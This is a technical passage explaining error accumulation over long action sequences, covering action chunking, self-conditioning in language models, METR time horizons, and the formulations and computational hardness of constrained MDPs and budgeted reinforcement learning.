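Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, found that shortening the horizon is not the main reason chunking works. They compared chunking with a policy that chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. In their worst case, an ordinary policy's error grows as 2^H · ε. With chunks or delays of k steps, both methods have a bound of order (k + 1)^(H/k) · ε if the policy predicts the later actions equally well. For H = 50, the factor multiplying ε falls from about 10¹⁵ to 161,051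 at k = 10 and 676 at k = 25. An older observation helps because less error had built up when it was recorded, so it looks more like the expert's data.

Their success rates on simulated robot tasks, with the best settings for chunks and delays, show large gains:

| Tasks | Current observation, one action | Chunks of actions | Older observation, one action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% |
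| Libero-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% |

Smaller accumulated errors don't explain all of the gain. The human demonstrators sometimes paused, for example after gripping a drawer handle, and the current image alone doesn't show how long the pause has lasted. On Tool Hang, where a fixed delay recovered only half of the gain, choosing a random delay at each step raised success to 71.8 percent. Lazzati and colleagues attribute this to an effect like combining several different predictors.

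### The chance of an error-free run

In some tasks a single mistake is enough to ruin the run. If each step fails with probability ε, independently of the others, the probability of getting through H steps without an error is (1 − ε)^H. Setting this equal to a required success rate s and solving for H gives

H = ln s / ln(1 − ε)

At 99 percent accuracy per step, a run has even odds of being error-free at about 69 steps. At 99.9 percent it is about 693 steps. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a test of single steps, makes the feasible run ten times as long. (A limit on the chance of *any* violation during a run involves the same arithmetic.)

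*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains on short tests can hide large gains on long tasks. The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that the system never corrects a mistake. The paper then tests whether the error rate of language models stays constant.

### Language models that see their own mistakes

The task was to keep a running total. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, it received one word and had to look up its number and add it to the total. Sinha and colleagues supplied both the knowledge and the plan, so the model only had to carry out the steps.

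All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15 when it was tested without writing out any reasoning. A constant error rate would produce that result only if accuracy were about 95.5 percent per turn from the start, but accuracy fell as the run went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a wrong total carried over from earlier turns does not explain the drop.

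The decline could have come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained no errors, the largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect, but the smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length contributed to their decline. All the models, including the largest, did worse as the share of errors increased.

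Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. It resembles the distribution shift of the cloned racing driver, because a model's earlier answers are part of the state in which it gives the next one. A language model learns largely by predicting how text continues, and a likely continuation of a text full of wrong sums is another wrong sum.

Two changes removed most or all of the self-conditioning effect. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. For models without such training, deleting the earlier history reduced self-conditioning because past mistakes could no longer affect the next step. Telling a model to check its own work did not fully solve the problem.

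Reasoning also increased the number of additions models could do in a single turn. Without it, even very large models failed at more than about six. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80 percent accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Assuming a constant error rate, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. These models date from 2025, and adding up a list is an unusually simple task that could in principle be done in parallel. However, Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in more realistic tests of agents, including web shopping.

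### A comparison with METR's time horizons

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete, based on the time a skilled person needs for it. A model's 50 percent *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80 percent horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time. If every minute of task length carried the same risk of failure, the 80 percent horizon would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the 50 percent horizon.

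METR reported a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on its older task suite. From that figure, the constant-error model predicts an 80 percent horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR reported 27 minutes, or 0.09 times the 50 percent horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 was much less reliable on short tasks than one would expect from its performance on long ones.

A rising error rate within each run can't explain this gap, because it would concentrate failures in the longer tasks and put the ratio above 0.32, not below it.

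Differences between tasks are a better explanation. If a model's risk of failure were 0.1 percent per minute of task length on two-thirds of tasks and 3 percent on the rest, it would complete about 80 percent of 27-minute tasks and 50 percent of 289-minute tasks. These rates almost exactly match the reported pair, even though the risk per minute stays constant within each task. Most failures on the 27-minute tasks would come from the difficult third. At 289 minutes, the model would fail nearly all of the difficult tasks, so nearly all its successes would come from the easier ones.

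The two horizons are not enough to show that this happened, because agents also repair some of their mistakes and a minute of human work is not a fixed number of model steps. Both horizons are estimated from a curve fitted to a limited set of tasks, so their ratio is also uncertain. But the gap is a good reason not to calculate a model's reliability on short tasks from its 50 percent horizon. Here the formula would have given an 80 percent horizon more than three times too long.

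## What it means to constrain a sequence of actions

If each step has an independent 1 percent chance of breaking a rule, about 63 percent of 100-step runs will contain at least one violation. The 1 percent figure would fully describe the risk of a single decision, but for a run the designer also has to decide whether the limit applies to each step, to the total for the run, or to the chance of any violation. The same policy can satisfy one of these limits and fail another.

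### The constrained MDP

A *constrained MDP* is an MDP with a cost c(s, a) for each action and a limit L. In the standard version, the task is to find the policy that maximizes

E[Σₕ r(sₕ, aₕ)] subject to E[Σₕ c(sₕ, aₕ)] ≤ L

Here E is the average over the runs the policy could produce, and both sums cover the H steps of a run. In the board game, c might be 1 for each move that starts on a marked square and 0 for any other move. With L = 0.1, the player may make at most one such move per ten games on average. A designer can also set separate limits on several costs, such as battery use and noise for a delivery drone.

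This version is popular partly because costs add up over a run just as rewards do. Working backward from the last step gives a policy's expected cost in the same way as its expected reward, and a training method can subtract weighted costs from rewards. The chance of at least one violation doesn't add up across steps, because a run with two violations counts the same as a run with one.

### Seven kinds of limit

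*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations. In the table, U is the set of unsafe states, δ is a small probability, and Lₕ is a limit that may differ from step to step.

| What the limit applies to | Formula | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[Σₕ c(sₕ, aₕ)] ≤ L | Fuel used over many trips |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | E[number of steps with sₕ in U] ≤ L | A robot at a disaster site |
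| Chance of ever entering an unsafe state | P(sₕ in U for some h) ≤ δ | Landing a spacecraft |
| Expected cost at each step | E[c(sₕ, aₕ)] ≤ Lₕ for every h | Side effects of each dose of a drug |
| Total cost, with certainty | P(Σₕ c(sₕ, aₕ) ≤ L) = 1 | A robot with one battery charge |
| Cost at each step, with certainty, fixed limit | P(c(sₕ, aₕ) ≤ L) = 1 for every h | Force on a robot's joints |
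| Cost at each step, with certainty, varying limit | P(c(sₕ, aₕ) ≤ Lₕ) = 1 for every h | Speed limits along a road |

Theடisaster site and the speed limits are examples from Wachi and colleagues. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) give the examples of the spacecraft and the robot's joints in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*. They point out that exceeding a joint's limit even once can ruin the hardware. Limiting the average doesn't prevent this, so designers often add a separate component that checks every action.

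The formulas also don't specify when the limit starts to apply. According to Wachi and colleagues, methods that limit a total usually aim to satisfy the limit only after training. Methods that guarantee the limit at every step usually try to satisfy it during training too, which matters if training involves a real robot or patient.

### With one step, seven become three

When H = 1, there is only one cost, so a limit on the total and a limit on each step are the same thing. The seven formulations reduce to three:

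- **Expected cost.** The limits on expected total cost and on expected cost at each step both become E[c] ≤ L.
- **Probability.** The expected number of times that a single event happens is just its probability. Limiting the expected visits to unsafe states is therefore the same as limiting the chance of entering one. (The action can't change the context in a one-step problem, so "unsafe state" has to mean a bad result of the action.)
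- **Certainty.** The last three rows of the table all become P(c ≤ L) = 1.

A one-step problem is simpler to specify in that the designer doesn't have to choose how to combine the steps. The designer still has to choose between an average, a probability and a guarantee.

Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, study one-step limits that apply separately in each round. One of their examples is an app that sends notifications to keep customers engaged. The cost is based on the chance that a customer tires of the notifications and opts out. Recording this chance as an immediate cost keeps the problem one-step only if the chance doesn't depend much on how many notifications the customer has already received.

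They contrast such limits with a budget shared by all rounds, where the actions still available depend on what the system has already spent. The advertiser in the first section, who had money for one more display, was working under a shared budget.

### Two policies with the same average

Policy A commits exactly one violation in every 100-step run, at a random step. Policy B commits none in 99 runs out of 100, and in the remaining run it commits a violation at every step. Both policies have an expected total of 1 violation per run and a 0.01 probability of a violation at each step.

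| Limit | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost at most 1 | Passes | Passes |
| Expected cost at most 0.01 at each step | Passes | Passes |
| Chance of any violation at most 5% | Fails (100%) | Passes (1%) |
| Total cost at most 1, with certainty | Passes (always 1) | Fails (sometimes 100) |
| No cost at any step, with certainty | Fails | Fails |

In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) object to expected-cost limits because of policies like A. Such a limit can allow a violation in every run, as long as the average total cost stays within the limit.

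Whether A or B is preferable depends on what a violation is. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes violations that can be reversed, such as a building reaching 26 °C in summer instead of 23 °C, from those that can't. If a step is an hour, A gives everyone one warm hour, which seems better than B's occasional four days without relief. But if a violation is a plane crash, B seems better, because every flight crashes under A, and B's 99 violations after the first add no further harm.

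Some limits fall between those in the table. *Conditional value at risk*, which Kushwaha and colleagues describe as a common way to limit financial losses, is the average cost over the worst runs. For the worst 5 percent of runs, it is 1 for A and 20 for B. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a limit on the chance that the total cost exceeds some threshold:

P(Σₕ c(sₕ, aₕ) > L) ≤ δ

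Setting L = 0 gives the limit on the chance of any violation, and setting δ = 0 gives the limit on total cost that must hold with certainty. With L = 1 and δ = 5 percent, both A and B pass. A designer who wants to rule out both can impose two limits, one on the chance of any violation and one on the total cost.

### From a whole run to single steps

It is often easier to check a limit at each step than over a whole run. The *union bound*, also called Boole's inequality, connects the two:

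P(at least one violation) ≤ P(violation at step 1) + … + P(violation at step H)

Keeping the chance of a violation below δ/H at each step is therefore enough to keep it below δ for the whole run. A 5 percent limit over 100 steps becomes 0.05 percent per step. The shares can be unequal as long as they add up to no more than δ, so a risky step can have a larger share than a safe one. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) warns that in general the problem becomes intractable if an optimizer also has to choose the shares. In an MDP, the designer can avoid fixing the shares by limiting the expected number of violations, which is the sum of the per-step chances.

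The bound is close to the true chance of a violation when violations are rare and independent. At 0.05 percent per step, the true chance over 100 steps is 4.88 percent, just under the 5 percent allowed. The bound is exact for policy A, whose violations never occur in the same run. But for policy B it gives 100 × 1 percent = 100 percent, when the true chance is 1 percent. It is too high because the sum counts every violation, even when several occur in the same run.

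As a result, the union bound can make the more dangerous of two policies look safer. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) gives a three-step example. One policy has a 10 percent chance of becoming unsafe at the start and, if it does, stays unsafe for all three steps, so its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.3. The other has a 20 percent chance of becoming unsafe at the last step, so its expected number is 0.2. A method based on the union bound selects the second policy, although that policy is twice as likely to become unsafe.

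The same paper shows how to avoid the bound by adding to the state one bit that records whether the run has broken the limit. The first violation then has a cost of 1 and later violations have a cost of 0, so the expected total cost equals the probability of any violation. This makes the problem an ordinary constrained MDP with at most twice as many states.

Schmid and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated vehicle whose cheapest route led through an unsafe area:

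| Required chance of a safe run | Cost using the union bound | Cost using the extra bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,113 | 1,522 |
| 60% | 5,822 | 4,122 |

In a fishing problem, the goal was to catch as much as possible over 100 steps, with at least a 75 percent probability that the stock stayed above a critical level throughout. No policy qualified under the union bound, but with the extra bit, one that caught about 130 units did. A stock that falls below the critical level almost never recovers, so the union bound's sum counts a single collapse halfway through as about 50 violations.

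If complete safety is achievable, the bound's conservatism disappears as the required safety approaches 100 percent, because zero expected violations is equivalent to zero chance of any violation. Chen and colleagues also bound the reward lost to this conservatism. For policies flexible enough to represent any rule, the loss is at most about λδ, where λ is the rate at which the best achievable reward rises as one relaxes the limit on the share of unsafe steps. But λ depends on δ, so a small δ doesn't guarantee a small loss.

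For a system that never stops running, a limit on risk over the whole run is usually impossible to meet. If every step carries at least some fixed risk, the chance of staying safe forever is zero. Schmid and colleagues note that designers of such systems usually limit the risk at each step instead.

### Giving up on some runs

Under the exact version, once a run has broken the limit, further violations carry no penalty, so the best policy no longer avoids them for the rest of that run. The simulated vehicle kept driving through the unsafe area, and the fishing policy caught all the remaining fish.

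Minimizing cost may even produce a policy that deliberately breaks the limit in some runs. Suppose that doing nothing costs 0 but always fails, while trying costs 1 and succeeds half the time. If at least a quarter of runs must succeed, the lowest-cost policy is to toss a coin and try in only half of them. This example comes from a 2026 paper by Schmid and colleagues, who argue that the cost of failed runs is often irrelevant. For instance, the battery a drone saves by crashing doesn't matter. If only the cost of successful runs counts, trying every time is just as good as tossing a coin, and half of all runs succeed instead of a quarter.

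One experiment used a simulated delivery robot that had to arrive safely with a probability of 60 percent. The standard policy abandoned some deliveries to save energy and took a long, safe route on the others. When the objective counted only the energy used in successful runs, the average for those runs fell from 21.8 to 19.7, but failed runs could then use a lot of energy. The problem is still a constrained MDP, but its state has to include the energy used so far.

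### How discounting hides late violations

Wachi and colleagues discount costs, just like rewards, in every formulation that adds them up over a run. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a cost at step 500 counts for 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent, of the same cost at the start.

Suppose a run never ends, γ is 0.99, and the limit on the discounted total of violations is 1. A policy that commits a violation at each of the first two steps and never again has a total of 1.99 and fails. A policy that commits none for 500 steps and then one at every step forever has a total of 0.66 and passes. Discounting makes sense if γ is the probability that the run continues at each step, because most runs would then end before step 500. It makes much less sense if γ is set below 1 only to make training work better.

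Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, had this practical reason for discounting when they trained policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone. They also worked out how much it weakens the guarantee. Without discounting, an allowance of δ/H per step keeps the chance of any violation below δ. If the system discounts both the violations and the allowances, the guarantee rises from δ to δκ, where

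κ = (1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ^−(H−1)) / H

For γ = 0.99 and a run of 100 steps, κ is about 1.7, so a 5 percent limit guarantees only at most 8.6 percent. A policy can reach that figure by saving all its violations for the last step, where each one counts for 37 percent of full weight. Over 500 steps, κ is about 30 and the bound rises to 150 percent, which guarantees nothing. Dividing the allowance by κ restores the original limit but makes the policy more cautious about early violations than necessary.

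### Which limits can replace which

Some conversions between formulations are trivial. Limiting visits to unsafe states is the same as limiting expected total cost if every step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 0. A fixed limit is a special case of a varying limit.

For the chance of ever entering an unsafe state, Wachi and colleagues give only a *conservative approximation*, the union bound, which sets a stricter limit that some harmless policies fail. They keep the original set of states, whereas Schmid and colleagues get an exact conversion by adding a bit that records whether a violation has already occurred. More complicated rules need more memory. For example, "avoid this area unless the alarm has sounded" requires the state to include whether the alarm has sounded.

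A limit that the total cost must satisfy with certainty becomes a limit on each step if the system tracks its remaining budget. Costs are never negative, so the total stays within the limit L exactly when no step costs more than the remaining budget. With discounting, the unspent budget grows by a factor of 1/γ at every step. At γ = 0.99, an unspent budget of 1 grows to 152 by step 500, which is enough to allow a violation at every step from then on.

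Wachi and colleagues convert the limit on *expected* total cost in a similar way, using the expected remaining budget as the limit for each step. They conclude that limits on single steps are more general. But a designer could not write these limits down in advance, because the remaining budget depends on what the policy does at earlier steps. Suppose there are two steps and a total limit of 1. A policy that incurs a cost of 1 at only the first step satisfies the total limit, and so does a policy that incurs a cost of 1 at only the second. Fixed limits that allow both policies must be at least 1 at each step, so they also allow a policy that incurs a cost of 1 at both steps, which exceeds the total limit.

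If the total must stay within a limit in every run, the limit for each step must depend on how much the system has already used in the current run, which is easy to record. If only the expected total must stay within the limit, the limit for each step must depend on how much the policy uses on average over all possible runs, including those that went differently from the current one.

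## Why a shared limit cannot be enforced one state at a time

Without a limit, a planner can find the best action for each state separately by working backward, as in the board game. With a limit on expected total cost, it can no longer treat states separately, because any cost in one branch leaves less of the limit for every other branch, even if the two branches can never occur in the same run.

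### Haviv's example

Moshe Haviv published a small example of this in 1996, and *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) examines it in detail. A run starts in state x and never ends. Half of all runs enter a branch that earns nothing and has 20 percent of its steps in bad states. The other half reach state y, the only state where there is a choice. Action a leads to a branch that earns $10 per step and rarely visits bad states. Action b leads to one that earns $20 per step and has 10 percent of its steps in bad states. The limit on the expected share of steps in bad states is 12.5 percent.

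If a run starts at y, b is better than a because it gives twice the reward and its expected share, 0.1, is within the limit. If the run starts at x, choosing b at y makes the expected share 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, which exceeds the limit. The best policy from x therefore takes a at y and gets half the reward there.

The best action at state y differs between the two cases only because of what happens in *other* runs. The actions, rewards and transitions at y are the same in both cases, and a run that has reached y can no longer enter the branch that earns nothing.

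How much of the limit remains for y? The runs that never get there use up 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of the 0.125, which leaves 0.025. Only half of all runs reach y, so each of those may spend 0.025 / 0.5 = 0.05 of its steps in bad states. In general, if runs reach y with probability p and the others have an average cost of m, the limit that remains at y is

L_y = (L − (1 − p) · m) / p

If only a fifth of runs missed y, this limit would be about 0.106, and b would be acceptable.

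### Does Bellman's principle fail?

Under Bellman's principle, an optimal policy remains optimal from every state it reaches. Haviv concluded that his example violates the principle because the best policy from x is not the best from y.

Chong and colleagues reply that the policy is still optimal at y, but for a problem with a limit of 0.05 instead of 0.125. They prove that adjusting the limit in this way works for any policy that meets a standard set of optimality conditions, in which each unit of cost has a weight. They also point out that an older textbook wording of the principle requires the remaining decisions to be optimal for the state reached, but doesn't require the limit to stay the same.

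Both readings lead to the same action. But the adjusted limit doesn't give a planner an easy way to compute the policy, because the value 0.05 depends on p and m, and so on the starting state and on what the policy does in other branches. In a larger problem, those branches contain choices too, and their remaining limits depend on what the policy does at y. The planner can't work backward from the last step, because it would need the solutions for the other branches before it could solve any one branch.

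Haviv's example contains only one decision, so this difficulty doesn't require a long sequence of choices. It can also arise in a contextual bandit if a single average limit covers all contexts, but not if the limit applies to each context separately.

### Squander or save

The adjusted limit can also be far too loose. In another example from Chong and colleagues, a person has a tiny chance of winning a lottery. A winner can save or squander the money, and a loser can choose whether to buy a yacht. The expected share of time spent broke must not exceed 30 percent. Losers who buy the yacht are broke 40 percent of the time, and those who don't are broke 20 percent of the time. Since almost everyone loses, letting losers buy the yacht would break the limit.

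Each loser then leaves 0.1 of the allowance unused, and all of it passes to the winners. If the chance of winning is one in 1,000, the limit for a winner is (0.3 − 0.999 × 0.2) / 0.001 = 100.2. A share of time can't exceed 1, so this doesn't restrict winners. Chong and colleagues find that the optimal policy squanders the money whenever the chance of winning is below one in 11. The policy can do this because winners are rare, not because they have more money.

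Both examples lack a property called *time consistency*, which requires that a decision not depend on events we already know can't happen. Chong and colleagues take this definition from Alexander Shapiro, who works on optimization under uncertainty. Economists have found the same problem in portfolio planning and in the choices of people whose tastes change.

Time consistency matters for any system that replans. A program that reaches y and solves the problem again with the original limit of 0.125 will choose b. Each plan meets the limit when the program makes it, but over many runs from x the share of bad steps is 0.15.

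Haviv's remedy was to apply the limit to every run instead of to the average. A policy is then acceptable at x exactly when it is acceptable at every state it can reach. This rule would stop the lottery winner from squandering the money, but in Haviv's example it leaves no acceptable policy, because half of all runs enter the branch with a share of 0.2 whatever the policy does.

Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only the consequences of decisions. A choice at y cannot affect the branch that earns nothing, so they would apply the limit only to the branches that follow a and b, which would make b the right choice. This is reasonable if the limit is a standard of conduct for the decision-maker. But if the limit is a cap on total pollution, pollution from the branch that earns nothing still counts.

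### Solving for all states at once

For a limit on expected cost, a planner can avoid the circular calculation by choosing what to do in every state simultaneously. Dolgov and Durfee (2011), in *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences*, describe the usual method, a *linear program*, which maximizes a weighted sum subject to linear equations and inequalities. Its variables are visit frequencies. For each state s and action a, x(s, a) is the expected number of times that the policy takes a in s, with later visits discounted by γ. The program is:

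maximize Σ r(s, a) · x(s, a)

subject to

- Σₐ x(s′, a) = α(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s, a) for every state s′
- Σ c(s, a) · x(s, a) ≤ L
- x(s, a) ≥ 0

Here α(s′) is the probability that a run starts in s′. The equation for each state requires the policy to enter and leave that state equally often, allowing for starts and discounting. The cost limit is one more inequality, covering all states together. The policy's probability of taking action a in state s is x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s.

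Dolgov and Durfee give the example of a delivery company that earns more from carrying appliances than furniture, but appliances wear out its truck faster. Without a limit, the best policy alternates between a year of delivering appliances and a year of servicing the truck. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and each of the truck's three conditions equally likely at the start, the visit frequencies are about 4.9 for appliance deliveries, 4.8 for services and 0.3 for repairs of a broken truck. They add up to 10, the effective horizon. If the company were limited to four services, it would add the inequality x(worn truck, service) ≤ 4 and solve the program again.

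The optimal policy may have to choose actions at random. A linear program of this kind has an optimal solution with no more nonzero variables than it has equations and limits. Without a cost limit, there is one equation per state, so one action per state is enough. A cost limit allows one more nonzero variable, so the policy may have to mix two actions in one state. If action a in Haviv's example never led to bad states, tossing a fair coin at y would use exactly the remaining 0.05 and raise average earnings there from $10 to $15 per step.

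An unconstrained discounted MDP always has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. Dolgov and Durfee note that under a limit on expected cost, the optimal policy is generally neither deterministic nor the same for every starting state. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, also stress that the optimal policy often depends on the distribution of starting states. If that distribution changes after training, a policy can exceed its limit even though every action still has the same effects.

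### Three offers and a budget

A limit that must hold in every run doesn't depend on other runs, but each choice within a run still affects which later choices the limit allows. Suppose a player receives three offers in sequence and can take or skip each one. The first is worth 10 points and costs 6. Each of the other two is worth 7 points and costs 5. The total cost can't exceed 10.

| Policy | Average reward | Total cost |
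|---|---|---|
| Take every offer that is still affordable | 10 | 6 |
| Skip the first offer and take the other two | 14 | 10 |
| Take the first, then the second with probability 0.8 | 15.6 | 11 in 80% of runs, 6 in the rest |

The greedy policy takes the first offer and then can't take either of the others without exceeding the limit. The best policy that always stays within the limit gives up the most valuable offer.

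The last policy in the table is the solution of the linear program. It always takes the first offer, which earns the most per unit of cost, and takes a second offer with probability 0.8, which uses the remaining 4 units on average. Its average cost is 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 6 = 10, so it meets the limit on average but exceeds it in four runs out of five. The extra 1.6 points come from those violations.

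A player who must respect the limit in every run can work backward again by including the remaining budget in the state. If the player takes the first offer, 4 units remain and the later offers are worth nothing. If the player skips it, 10 units remain and the later offers are worth 14. The player compares 10 + 0 for taking the first offer with 0 + 14 for skipping it.

The budget matters even more when costs are random. Suppose the first step costs 0 or 5 with equal probability, whatever the player does, and the limit is 5. The second step offers 100 points at a cost of 5. A policy that knows what the first step cost can accept whenever that cost was 0, for an average of 50 points, while a policy that doesn't know must always refuse. Increasing the 100 points can make this gap arbitrarily large. McMahan and Zhu (2024) prove in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that policies that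 ignore past costs can be arbitrarily bad in this way, even with one state, two actions and two steps.

### Why strict limits can be hard to compute with

McMahan and Zhu study limits on a total that builds up during a run, where the total must stay within the limit at every moment, with certainty. A car, for example, can't use fuel that it will buy later. They prove that finding the best policy under such a limit is NP-complete even with one state, two actions and no randomness. Nobody knows a fast general method for any NP-complete problem, and finding one would give fast methods for all of them.

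The proof extends the three-offer problem to more offers. Choosing which offers to take is the *knapsack problem*, a standard NP-complete problem of packing the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. Each item is a step, its value is the reward for taking it, and its weight is the cost.

Randomizing doesn't help here. If a random policy never breaks the limit, then every action it might take is safe, so always choosing the one that leads to the highest value does at least as well. This argument fails for a limit on the average, where a run below the limit can offset a run above it. The linear program solves the average version in polynomial time, but only if the policy may randomize. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, notes that finding the best *deterministic* policy under an average limit is also NP-hard.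 With three fixed offers, this is because a deterministic policy reaches the same total in every run, so a limit on its average is also a limit on each run.

In a one-step problem, none of this arises. The player discards the actions that cost too much and takes the best of the rest.

Many sequential problems are still easy to solve. With a budget of 10 and whole-number costs, the remaining budget has only 11 possible values, so the backward method is fast however many offers there are. Problems become hard when costs need many digits, because nearly every set of offers can then have a different total, and 15 offers have 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible sets. In a test by McMahan and Zhu with random values and costs, their exact method took about a minute with only 15 steps.

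### Approximate solutions

Rounding costs down to multiples of some unit can reduce the number of totals. McMahan and Zhu solved 100-step problems in about two seconds using a version of this whose policies may exceed the limit by up to 10 percent. Each resulting policy earns at least as much as the best policy that stays within the limit.

If the budget is strict, the planner can run the same method with a smaller budget, so that any excess still fits within the real one. For the three offers, a 10 percent reserve means planning with a budget of about 9.1. The two 7-point offers together cost 10, so they no longer fit, and the guaranteed reward falls from 14 to 10, though the method might still find the better policy. A tiny change in a strict limit can cause a jump like this. In McMahan and Zhu's random tests, however, the strict and relaxed versions earned nearly the same reward.

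McMahan later found a polynomial-time method that keeps to the limit exactly and comes within any chosen distance of the best reward. It computes the lowest cost of reaching each reward target. For the three offers, earning at least 10 points costs 6, at least 14 costs 10, and more than 14 costs at least 11. With a limit of 10, the best reward is therefore 14. The method rounds only the targets, not the costs, so rounding can lose a little reward but can't break the limit.

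The method works for deterministic policies with a limit on expected cost, on total cost in every run, or on accumulated cost at every moment. For the last two, restricting the search to deterministic policies loses nothing. The rewards have to satisfy mild conditions. The method takes polynomial time but can still be slow, because the bound on computing time grows with the seventh power of the horizon, so doubling the number of steps multiplies it by 128.

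Other limits remain out of reach in the worst case. With two strict limits, for example on both fuel and time, McMahan and Zhu prove that finding any policy that satisfies them is already NP-hard, however little it earns. McMahan also excludes limits on the chance that total cost exceeds a threshold. (The extra bit from the previous section does handle the chance of ever entering an unsafe state.)

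### Independent customers, shared stock

The advertiser in the first section had independent visitors but one budget for all of them. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) introduced a general model of such problems. A learner repeatedly chooses an action, which yields a reward and uses up some amount of one or more resources. In the version in the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), time is one of the resources, and the process stops when any resource runs out.

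The standard example is a seller with a fixed stock who offers each customer a price. A sale to one customer doesn't affect what the next is willing to pay. With unlimited stock, this is an ordinary bandit problem, and the seller only has to learn which price earns the most per customer. *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Supply* (2011) explains that when stock is limited, that price may sell everything too early, when a higher price would have earned more in total.

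Say a seller has 20 items and 100 customers. Half the customers would pay $10, and a fifth would pay $16. The lower price earns $5 per customer on average, and the higher one earns $3.20. But at $10 the stock runs out after about 40 customers, and the seller takes in $200. At $16, the seller makes about 18 sales and takes in about $295.

The seller in this example knows the demand, but a learner has to discover it, and every sale at a badly chosen price uses up an item that could have earned more later. Badanidiyuru and colleagues say that low regret is significantly harder to achieve here than in ordinary bandit problems, but they gave the first pricing method whose regret grows more slowly than the stock, even when measured against the best policy that can change its price between sales. The customers' independence helps a great deal. In the example, one well-chosen price sells most of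 the stock, so the seller loses little by not adjusting it after every sale.

A shop can close when its stock runs out, but stopping at the limit is a poor model of safety, where exceeding the limit is itself the harm. McMahan and Zhu make this objection to versions of this rule for MDPs that end a run when it exceeds its budget but let the agent keep the reward earned so far. The agent then has an incentive to take unsafe actions.

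### Learning with the remaining budget in the state

The budget can be part of the state even when a program has to learn by trial and error. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, do this by changing the environment and leaving the learning method as it is. The program sees the original state together with the remaining budget z, which starts at the limit and falls with every cost:

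zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ) / γ

(If costs are not discounted, γ is 1.) Once z falls below zero, the program receives a large fixed penalty at every step instead of its ordinary reward. The new problem has no separate constraint, so the Bellman equation holds, and the best action depends on both the state and z. With an infinite penalty, any policy with a finite loss stays within the budget with certainty. In practice the penalty has to be finite, so the guarantee is only approximate.

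Sootla and colleagues added the budget to three standard learning methods and tested them on swinging up a simulated pendulum. In 500 test runs per method, none of the resulting policies exceeded the budget, while methods that limit the average cost exceeded it in some runs. Even with no violations in 500 runs, the true violation rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6 percent.

On a double pendulum, the methods that limit the average cost learned policies that favored reward from some starting positions and safety from others. The average cost was acceptable, but some runs were about as unsafe as if there had been no limit. In a harder task, in which a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe area, Sootla and colleagues' method also exceeded the limit in a few runs, and its average reward was lower.

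They also kept the penalty but hid the remaining budget from the program. On the double pendulum, the program became too cautious, leaving much of the budget unused and performing worse at the task. Hiding the budget did little harm when the task was to swing up a single pendulum, because every test run started from nearly the same position and so had used about the same amount of the budget by any given step.

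One policy can also serve several budgets. Policies trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well with budgets of 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, though a few runs went over budget. Training with randomly chosen budgets between 5 and 100 helped policies stay within the limit more reliably. However, the method does not prevent violations during training.

The main disadvantage is that the state space grows. If the budget has 11 possible levels, the board game's 32 states become 352. With three separate budgets of 11 levels each, they become 32 × 11³ = 42,592. Sootla and colleagues warn that more states usually require more data, and that penalizing use of the budget may require less. They suggest using the rule for how the budget changes, which is already available to the program.

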